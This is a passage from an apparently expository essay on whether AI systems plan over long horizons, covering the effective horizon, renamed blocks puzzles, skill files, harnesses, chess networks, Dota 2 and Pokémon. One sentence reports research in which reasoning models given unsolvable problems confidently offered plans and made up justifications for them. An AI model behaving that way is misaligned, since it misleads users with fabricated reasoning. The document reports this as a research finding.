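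### How far ahead a learner has to look

Delayed reward is hardest to learn from when only one sequence of actions earns any reward. With 3 possible actions at each of 50 steps, an agent might have to take about $10^{25}$ steps to find that sequence. But common learning algorithms take under 1.5 million steps to solve the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which have the same number of possible action sequences.

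Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tried to explain such gaps in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They took 155 tasks without randomness from well-known test collections: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of generated video games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. The tasks were 10 to 200 steps long, and they listed every state of each one, sometimes tens of millions of states.

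They found that in about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent could choose perfectly by picking the action that would do best on average if all its later actions were random. The two-step example shows when this works. Suppose B leads to a choice between 10 and 0, and A to a choice between 6 and 5. With a random second choice, A is worth 5.5 on average and B only 5, so the agent picks A and misses the 10. But if B leads to 10 whatever the agent does next, B averages 10 and the agent picks it. The reward comes equally late in both cases, but it is much easier to learn from when the benefit of a good first step survives later mistakes.

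Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure. Their algorithm tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random continuations, and takes the first action of the sequence that scores best. If there are $A$ actions to choose from at each step, the effective horizon is

$$H = \min_k\,(k + \log_A m_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of random continuations that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Suppose there are 4 actions, and looking one action ahead is enough if the algorithm averages 64 continuations for each. Since 64 is $4^3$, the effective horizon is at most $1 + 3 = 4$, however long the task is. The algorithm needs $T^2A^H$ steps in total, where $T$ is the length of the task. For the opening of Freeway, $H$ is at most 10.2, although $T$ is 50.

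The effective horizon predicted actual learning much better than length did. The researchers ran PPO, a popular algorithm, on all 155 tasks and compared its results with several theoretical estimates. Among the tasks PPO solved, the estimate based on effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, against 0.24 for the worst-case estimate based on length. It also predicted whether PPO would succeed within five million steps with 86% accuracy. The worst-case estimate was 63% accurate, barely above the 61% from always guessing success. For a second algorithm, DQN, the effective horizon had a negligible advantage in predicting success, since two older estimates were already 85% accurate.

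Laidlaw and colleagues also replaced the random continuations with those of a partly trained agent, so the effective horizon depends on the learner as well as the task. Someone who has organised ten conferences will probably handle the steps after choosing a venue reasonably well, whereas a novice's other mistakes may hide the venue's advantages. A language model trained on a lot of text about conferences may similarly have a shorter effective horizon than an untrained one. If so, the signal should fade more slowly than Barak and Edelman's argument suggests.

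But nobody can calculate the effective horizon of a real conference, because the definition requires a complete table of situations and what every action does in each. It also leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to similar ones. The later paper *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) deals with tasks that involve chance, but its test cases are still video games.

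### Experience and obstacles

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a similar term for something quite different in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She was trying to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her "effective horizon length" is how much experience a model must process, on average, before its developers can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. She measures it in subjective seconds, roughly the time a person would need for the same experience. In her formula, training computation is proportional to this horizon, so a task with a one-hour horizon takes 3,600 times as much computation to train for as one with a one-second horizon, if everything else is equal.

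Late consequences, noisy scores and rare events all lengthen a task's horizon in Cotra's sense. A fraud filter that checks each payment separately doesn't need to plan. But if one payment in ten million causes most of the losses, it may take a very long time to tell whether a new version is better, so this separable task can have a long horizon.

The reverse can also happen. Cotra imagines a simulated body that is very hard to learn to move, and a reward that comes only after it has moved left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move takes a huge number of short lessons, but learning to keep going left may take only a few long ones. With a million one-step lessons and ten 10,000-step lessons, the average lesson is about 1.1 steps long. She thinks something like this may have happened in the video game Dota 2. OpenAI's system had a training horizon of about two minutes in games of about twenty,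 but it played well because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

Cotra considered any horizon from a second to several years plausible for a transformative AI, and called the horizon's length her biggest source of uncertainty. She also listed ways to shorten it, such as rewarding behaviour that people expect to be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth, or training a model on short steps of reasoning and combining them. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* uses her idea to argue that AI systems used to do badly on long tasks because most of their training consisted of short tasks that were easy to grade. It also suggests that people handle long projects by dividing them into stages, using skills that work for a project of any length. If so, dividing a project well matters more than practising twenty-year projects.

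Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes long-horizon tasks by the need to overcome unforeseen obstacles. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he describes them as steering a complicated world into a particular state despite surprises along the way. He says an AI that keeps finding new routes to the same result "wants" that result in the behaviourist sense, by which he makes no claim about what goes on inside it. He gives the example of a blender that spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. Soares regards the difference as one of degree and accepts that chess programs already show some of this behaviour.

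Soares's criterion includes steering around unexpected obstacles, which the two-step example leaves out. All the payments there are known in advance, so a good plan never needs revising. A real conference plan does, because speakers drop out. But handling obstacles doesn't always take foresight. A program that restarts a server whenever it crashes can keep it running through many surprises by following a fixed rule. The blocks puzzle, by contrast, requires foresight but contains no surprises. Soares is probably right that the hardest real projects require both foresight and the ability to handle surprises, but a system that can't look ahead could still score well on a test of persistence.

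### Attempts to measure dependence

The 2025 paper *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* comes closest to testing Soares's criterion. It uses cheap, automatically generated tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, which its researchers suspect are necessary for long autonomous work. It reports a correlation of 0.95 between a simple adaptability test and results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software. However, better models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that SWE-bench requires adaptability.

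Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened household tasks in controlled steps. GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and finally 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 4%. Accumulating slips could produce this decline as easily as poor planning. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) warns against inferring the cause of failure from such results, because a longer task may contain harder individual decisions, fill the model's context with irrelevant text, or let early actions change the state on which later decisions depend. Isolating the last of these requires measuring how much worse an agent does than its results on matched short tasks would predict.

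*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (November 2026) tested six models that choose actions in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Some tasks require the agent to put two objects in place, in either order. Others require it to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it in place. Both kinds have two subgoals, but only the second has a required order. One model, JEV, completed 71% of the two-object tasks, but only 11% of the cleaning tasks, 19% of the heating tasks and 16% of the cooling tasks. The other five models also did worse on all three ordered types. The researchers found that the models pursued an easier subgoal instead of the one they had to achieve first.

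This is some of the most direct evidence that dependence causes difficulty beyond the number of subgoals. The difficulty appears even though the subgoals are serializable in Korf's sense, since an agent that heats the potato first never has to undo anything. But heating a potato also requires finding and operating a microwave, which the two-object tasks don't, and judging by the percentages, there were only 16 to 27 tasks of each type. A better comparison would use the same objects and appliances in both versions and change only whether the order matters.

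The changed-last-stage test could do this for office work. An experimenter could give an agent the same conference brief twice, with the same budget and the same first decisions, and change only the number of people who will attend in person. If the agent rents the same hall both times, it is ignoring the later stage. If it rents a different hall, it is taking the later stage into account, but the experimenter would need experienced organisers or a good simulation to judge how well it does so, because nobody knows which hall is best for a real conference.

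## Whether following a ready-made procedure counts as planning

People disagree about whether an agent that follows a ready-made procedure is itself planning. An agent that rents the right hall for a conference may have worked out what the later stages require, or it may just know a good guide to organising conferences. In the second case, the people who wrote the guide had already done the planning, and the agent benefits without repeating their work.

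Most long human work follows known procedures. An accountant closing a company's year-end books makes hundreds of connected decisions but rarely invents their order. Some people conclude that planning normally means choosing the right procedure and filling in the details, so an AI system that does this is planning. Others call this retrieval and argue that such a system looks like a planner only as long as the procedure fits.

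### Scripts, recipes and skill files

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson described one kind of ready-made procedure, the script, in their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*. A script is a standard sequence of actions for a familiar situation, with roles to fill. In their restaurant script, a customer enters, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Schank and Abelson thought that people plan when they have no script, and that a plan turns into a script if they use it often enough. A first-time visitor might therefore have to plan a meal that a regular could order and eat by following the script.

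A planner that only combines stored procedures can still have a great deal of planning to do. A hierarchical task network, for example, stores recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. Suppose a planning program has to provide a conference dinner. One recipe is to book a restaurant and hire buses, and another is to bring in a caterer, which requires a hall with a kitchen. The program picks a recipe whose conditions hold, breaks down the resulting tasks the same way, and stops when only basic actions are left. Every step comes from a recipe, but the program may still have to search, because choosing the caterer rules out some of the halls. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in 1994 that if the recipes can take any form, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a solution exists. The problems Bylander studied are easier, since a computer can always solve them eventually.

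In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced "options" in 1999. An option has three parts:

$$o = (I, \pi, \beta)$$

$I$ is the set of situations in which the agent may start the option, $\pi$ is the policy it then follows, and $\beta$ gives the chance of stopping in each situation. Their example is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with options that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. If an option started in situation $s$ lasts $k$ steps and ends in situation $s_k$, its value is

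$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s_k)\right]$$

The $r$ terms are the rewards along the way, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $V(s_k)$ is the best total reward the agent can expect from the state where the option ends. This is the same calculation as in the choice between A and B, except that one decision now covers many actions, so the agent looks ahead from exit to exit instead of from square to square. Sutton, Precup and Singh also showed that dropping an option midway whenever another has a higher value works at least as well as always finishing it.

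Developers of AI agents now write procedures in ordinary language. Anthropic introduced "Agent Skills" in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. A skill for inviting speakers might contain a model letter and a program that checks for clashing sessions. The harness lets the agent find the skill and open it when it seems relevant. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million published skills, whose instructions had a median length of around 1,200 tokens. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted the contents of 90 such files into rules, background, examples, templates and redundant text.

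### The blocks puzzle in other words

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is the best-known defender of the retrieval view. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, he discusses the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The answer may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning the first time an interviewer asked it, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. Kambhampati wanted to know whether language models' answers to planning problems similarly depend on having seen such problems in training.

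He and his colleagues built a test called PlanBench, which includes 600 puzzles with three to five toy blocks. The model reads the rules, the starting arrangement and the goal, and writes a list of moves, which a program checks. None of the puzzles needs more than 16 moves.

In a second version, called Mystery Blocksworld, the researchers changed only the words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty such vocabularies. In the best-known one, picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking it "overcome" and unstacking it "feast". "C is on A" becomes "C craves A", so to move C from A to the table, the model has to feast C from A and then succumb C. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, because it uses only the conditions each action requires and changes. A model that reasons from the rules should also be able to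 solve the renamed version, but one that relies on remembered texts about toy blocks should fail.

Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, give these early results, as problems solved out of 600:

| Model | Original words | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 582 | 256 |
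| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

The first three models did about as badly as you would expect if the retrieval view were right. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview, both trained to reason before answering, are harder to classify because they solved many of the renamed puzzles, but far fewer than the originals.

A harder test has since given a very different result. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems from eight families, including deliveries, lifts and blocks. The block problems had up to 477 blocks. They also made a version of each problem with every name replaced by a random string. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with the original names and 231 with the random ones. The best conventional planner they tried, given half an hour per problem, solved 234 in both versions. GPT-5 fell from 205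 to 152 and R1 from 157 to 93, while GPT-4.1, an older model without this kind of reasoning, fell from 20 to none.

Replacing the names doesn't always prevent a model from recognising the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight families from their structure, including the blocks, and never recognised the other four. The researchers report that with the names replaced, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the families it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had relied on remembered solutions, it should have lost more where it didn't recognise the puzzle.

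### When the usual recipe doesn't fit

These scores are still weaker evidence of planning than they seem. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they found that Gemini often used the simple procedure of putting every block on the table and building up from there. A system could solve a puzzle with hundreds of blocks this way without comparing different orders of moves.

Asking for the shortest plan makes the test harder. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on puzzles in which it had to take certain blocks out of their towers and stack them in a given order. When each tower contains only one of these target blocks, a simple recipe is optimal. The model clears whatever is on top of each target and then stacks the targets. Clearing a block takes two actions, as does stacking each target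 after the first, which stays where it is. With $d_i$ blocks on top of target $i$ and $m$ targets, the shortest plan takes

$$C = 2(d_1 + \dots + d_m) + 2(m-1)$$

actions. Three targets with four, two and three blocks on top take 22.

The Google DeepMind researchers then put two targets in each tower, so the order of clearing can matter. If the place for a target is ready when the model reaches that target, the model can move it straight there. Otherwise the model has to put it on the table first, which adds two actions. Gemini found a valid plan about 58% of the time in both versions, but the share of puzzles it solved in the fewest possible actions fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans for the harder version were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

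This partly supports the retrieval side, because the model did worse when the familiar recipe no longer gave the best answer. However, it took unnecessary steps rather than failing outright. Whether that inefficiency is acceptable depends on the task. A few extra moves are harmless when stacking toy blocks, but a conference that costs 30% more than it should could bankrupt a small society.

Bohnet and colleagues are more positive about the model's planning than this result suggests. They distinguish simulation, which means tracking what is true after each move, from scripting, which means following a fixed sequence such as "unstack all". They favour simulation as the explanation, partly because Gemini consistently used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan. But following a script would also use a steady number of tokens per step, and they concede that they can't rule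 out that the model was repeating a pattern. When they rewrote the puzzle as a problem about abstract graphs, the model still solved many large cases, though it started making mistakes earlier. This is better evidence that its success doesn't depend on knowing about blocks.

### Kambhampati's position and the replies to it

Kambhampati et al. (2024), in *Position*, argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning by proposing plans for a separate program to check. Kambhampati has since accepted that reasoning models are a clear improvement. He calls them better generators, meaning that more of their guesses are correct. He still wants an outside check before anyone relies on a plan. When he and his colleagues gave such models problems with no solution, the models confidently offered plans anyway and made up justifications for them.

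Kambhampati attributes the improvement to training that keeps "compiling reasoning into retrieval". Reinforcement learning favours attempts that a checking program accepts, so the model learns to include in its guesses the work that the checker used to do afterwards. He notes that this requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, and that models trained on problems of one size quickly get worse at larger ones. He leaves open whether reasoning models have moved beyond what he calls approximate retrieval.

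He also objects to treating a model's written reasoning as a record of how it found the answer. In experiments published in 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues trained small models on mazes, each paired with the record of a search for the way out. They then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that each record was unrelated to its maze. Accuracy stayed high. If the same holds for large models, Gemini's step-by-step lists of blocks are poor evidence that it was simulating the puzzle, and a model could recognise a puzzle without mentioning it. However, the number of valid plans doesn't depend on how one interprets the reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when the names were replaced in the test by Corrêa and colleagues, which was harder than PlanBench.

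One could also reply that people routinely come to remember what they once had to reason out. A trainee organiser works out slowly why the venue comes before the fee, and ten years later simply knows it. Chess masters rely on remembered patterns too. It is more useful to ask how far such knowledge extends to new cases, which is why the puzzles with two targets in a tower are better evidence about planning than the puzzles with one.

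Another reply is that renaming also makes problems harder for people, and we don't conclude from this that people can't plan. In 1985 the psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon reported that people took 16 times as long, on average, to solve some disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi as others. People had to keep unfamiliar rules in mind while looking for a solution, which left less attention for the search.

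Something similar seems to happen to language models. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes tests with both misleading English words and gibberish. The misleading words were harder for Qwen3-32B, which produced longer reasoning and needed a larger token allowance to do well on them. If the only problem were a lack of familiar text to recall, gibberish should have been at least as hard. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the conditions in blocks puzzles a few at a time. The tested model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no conditions renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The whole drop came from moves that the model wrote incorrectly or that the rules didn't allow at that point. Some of these mistakes are slips in execution rather than bad choices about what to do.

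The extra burden can explain a moderate drop like this one, but it can't easily explain why GPT-4 went from solving 210 puzzles to solving one. So Kambhampati was probably right about the models he first tested.

### What a written procedure adds

If procedures matter this much, a model given a better one should complete longer tasks. Li and colleagues ran agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without expert-written skills. The skills could explain how to handle a class of problem but couldn't contain the task's answer. The researchers estimated that 53 of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours and 28 would take longer. With the skills, the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

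These figures are pass rates, not task lengths. If success rates fell with human working time as steeply as they did on METR's original tasks, the improvement would be equivalent to slightly more than doubling the time horizon. This conversion is rough. The effect on ordinary work is probably smaller, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

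The skills helped most in specialised work that models know less about. They added 28.8 percentage points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. On one network intrusion detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. In the tasks with the largest gains, the useful material included tested default settings and details of the file format the checking program required, and an agent without such details can fail no matter how well it plans.

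The skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks. Some of the skill files prescribed a needlessly complicated method, and others replaced a better method that the model would have used on its own. These files described one correct way to do the job but didn't explain when it applied. People who regard following a procedure as retrieval would expect this kind of failure, but it was small here, with a largest drop of 7.4 percentage points, or four of 54 runs.

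Each agent also received only the skills meant for its task, so the experiment mostly tested whether agents could follow a procedure. Choosing the right skill from a library of two million would be much harder, and the other side considers that choice a large part of planning.

### What a harness adds

The harness can make as much difference as a skill. WeaveBench is a set of 114 computer tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line. In its creators' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, but 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex, completing 35.1% of the tasks there and 14.9% in Claude Code.

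Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, quote these figures and describe a harness that puts the model through a fixed routine. One copy of the model acts as manager, keeping a record of the work and setting one subtask, with the facts it requires and the conditions for success. A second copy does the subtask with a fresh context. A third inspects the resulting files or screens without changing them, and the manager marks the subtask as complete only if the inspection confirms it.

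The routine raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's pass rate on WeaveBench from 51.8% in Claude Code alone to 80.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. By the same rough conversion, the first gain would correspond to handling tasks nearly five times as long, and the second to tasks about one and a half times as long. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the score rose only from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three to nine of the 108 tasks.

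The routine is a template, but it contains no advice on how to do any particular task. The manager, which is the same model, still has to decide what comes next. The harness makes planning easier by keeping the record short and accurate. Chen and colleagues regard how much long-horizon ability comes from the model and how much from the harness as one of the field's most important open measurement problems. Experiments like this one can't fully separate the two, since the gain depends on both.

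### What the worker already has

The copy of the model that carries out a subtask for this manager has a nearly isolated task, because it receives what it needs and the inspector judges the result against conditions set in advance. A good template can isolate tasks in an organisation in the same way. Suppose the scientific society's organiser keeps a folder from the first conference, with the hall, the fee, the deadlines and the letters. The next year, someone who knows nothing about the rest of the event can take a page from it and ask five caterers for a quote for 300 people on 12 June. The conference still takes a year and about as many emails as before, but much of the work has become a series of isolated tasks for the people doing it.

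Whether a task is long-horizon therefore depends partly on what the worker already has. The hall and the speaker still affect each other's value, but the first organiser worked out the best combination and recorded it in the folder. If the society then decides that most people will attend online, that combination is wrong, and someone has to notice before signing the lease. To do so, they need to know why the first organiser chose it, which a list of steps may not explain.

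Claims about AI capability are hard to compare when some systems are given procedures to follow and others aren't. A company with detailed written procedures may get months of useful work from a system that would fail at the same job in a company without them. A tester can withhold a skill file, which gives an agent written instructions for a task, but can't remove the guides to organising conferences that were in the model's training data. So an agent's success at organising an ordinary conference is weaker evidence of planning than its success at organising an event that no guide describes.

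A template also moves the planning to whoever writes it, and models can write templates too. In one part of their study, Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks. The agents then did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no skills. Some of the skill files presented errors as fact. In other runs, the agent never found the file it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task. The result therefore doesn't show how well models can devise a procedure when that is their only job.

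Models may do better when the procedure is a program. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) consider it unreliable to ask a model for a finished plan in one go, and describe a shift towards having models write a solver for a whole family of problems. Writing a correct solver for the blocks puzzle requires understanding how the moves affect each other, while its user only has to enter the starting arrangement and the goal.

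## Games and whether strategy needs search

People on both sides of the argument about planning can cite chess as evidence. A game takes dozens of linked decisions, and a move that looks like a blunder may win it. But the result comes soon, a program can replay any position, and Barak and Edelman count winning as a short-term goal.

Games also let researchers test how well a program plays without search (comparing possible sequences of future moves before choosing one), which is hard to do elsewhere. In many chess programs, search is a separate component that researchers can switch off.

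### AlphaZero with and without its search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. Its neural network takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy, a probability for each move, and $v$ is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A tree search then simulates many lines of play. In the usual version of the method, the search picks the move $a$ at each position that has the highest

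$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average estimated result of the simulations that went through move $a$, and $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for it. $N$ is the number of simulations that reached the position, $N(a)$ is the number that then continued with $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried.

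Suppose the policy gives a natural move a probability of 60% and a queen sacrifice 4%, $c$ is 1, and an untried move counts as a draw. After 49 simulations, 38 of them through the natural move with an average result of 0.2, the natural move scores about 0.31 and the sacrifice 0.28. After 64 simulations, 50 of them through the natural move with the same average, the scores are about 0.29 and 0.32, so the search tries the sacrifice. If the positions that follow look good, the search will keep returning to the sacrifice.

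Training shifts the policy towards the moves the search tried most, and $v$ towards the actual results. The network's initial estimates then reflect what the search found, and the next search starts from them. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the search contributes using Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas.

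| Version | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value estimate only | 1992 | 2418 |
| With search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 |

A better value estimate can replace much of the search. AlphaZero with search should score about 98% against its own policy without search. But Leela is almost as strong as AlphaZero with search when it uses its value estimate to compare only the positions one move ahead.

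### Chess by judgement alone

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to imitate the results of search by the chess engine Stockfish. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken about 24 years if done one at a time. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the highest, without working through the opponent's replies.

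The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require several correct moves in a row, while AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. Memorizing positions can't explain the network's puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximation of Stockfish's search. Kambhampati's phrase about compiling reasoning into retrieval fits this well, since Stockfish did the searching in advance.

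The network had trouble finishing games it had almost won. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, and the network had no record of its own earlier moves. It could therefore start on one winning route, switch to another, and end up with a draw, even though each move was good on its own. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish, which uses search, choose the move whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%. Scores that favoured quicker checkmates might also have helped, so the lack of search may not have been the only cause.

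The same network's Lichess rating was only 2299 against other programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

Miłosz and colleagues also found that getting better at puzzles can make a network worse at chess. They trained a recent Leela network further in several ways. The version trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points, which gives it an expected score of only about 18% against the original. A puzzle is an isolated task taken from a game. The solver knows that it contains a winning move, but positions in a real game often have none, so the player has to work out whether there is one.

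Ruoss and colleagues' network also depends on familiar kinds of position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the network's play falls towards amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. The pieces move as usual, so the play of someone who worked everything out from the rules should decline much less.

### Looking ahead inside the network

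A network without an external search could still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for this in Leela's policy network, which keeps a separate representation for each square of the board. The paper uses about 22,500 puzzles, selected because the network solved them and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network foresees the checkmate, its representation of h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

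To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. Copying the activity for the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential square other than this one, the altered square and the first move's destination lowered them by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

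They also found a connection that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the second move's destination from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

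This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only in positions chosen because they seemed to need it. Jenner and colleagues also followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network considers alternatives. Disturbing the squares involved in one of two lines often made it choose the other. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that a newer Leela network processes candidate moves largely in parallel. So a network that chess programmers call "searchless" may be doing a limited search.

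A bad move does not prove that a system failed to look ahead, because a network can find the right move and then play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers had the right move but the final output was wrong. Most of the right moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When the researchers weakened its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

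This also happens in games other than chess. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent had no built-in planning component, but it formed internal plans, and changing those plans changed what it did.

Human masters also seem to combine recognition and search, so relying heavily on stored patterns doesn't distinguish the networks from people. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon argued in 1996 that masters store patterns covering much of the board, with slots for details that vary. They also noted that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played only a little below his usual strength against several strong opponents at once, with much less time for each move, and concluded that recognition matters more than search. Others have since found that grandmasters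 make more and bigger mistakes in faster games, so the time they spend calculating does help.

### Twenty thousand steps of Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base while seeing only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. It picked each action without tree search, using a neural network with a memory of what it had seen so far.

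In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned many of them early. The games used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters.

OpenAI Five's training gave little weight to distant rewards. OpenAI said in 2018 that it gradually raised the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay, from 0.998 to 0.9997. At 0.9997, a reward loses half its weight in about five minutes and keeps about 0.25% after 20,000 steps, so the final victory had little direct weight at the start of a game.

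The system could still learn to prepare for victory because it also earned rewards along the way, such as for collecting resources. Berner and colleagues set these rewards using the team's knowledge of the game and found them important for successful training. Barak thinks successful companies rely on similar short-term measures. People also scripted the order in which characters bought items, one of the game's longer-term decisions.

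OpenAI Five is therefore strong evidence that a policy can win a long game without explicit search, but weaker evidence that a policy can discover a long strategy, since people chose which intermediate results to reward. Nobody has shown that the network didn't look ahead internally, as Leela's does.

### Language models and Pokémon

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five practised one game a huge amount. Language models that play Pokémon haven't had that practice, but they have read about the game. The original Pokémon games take a person a few dozen hours and require exploring, training a team and solving simple puzzles.

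In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. Claude was stuck in one cave, Mt. Moon, for about three days. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in a harness built by an independent developer. Its first completed run took 813 hours and a second, with an improved harness, took about 406, according to Google's technical report. In August 2025 GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, by its streamer's count, where o3 had needed 18,184. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed.

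The early failures had several causes. The models read the screen badly, so Gemini's harness gave the model a text description of the map taken from the game's memory. Gemini also spent many hours looking for a drink called Tea, which a guard wants in the later remakes but which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. The plan was sensible but based on a false belief. The hours alone therefore don't show how much of the delay came from poor planning.

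Finishing Pokémon is weak evidence that an AI system can plan, because the internet is full of guides to the game. A better test would use games that nobody has written about.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Its 135 small turn-based games come with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is, and then reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved every game, while the leading models all scored below 1%.

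The scoring exaggerates the gap. On each level, a model's score is

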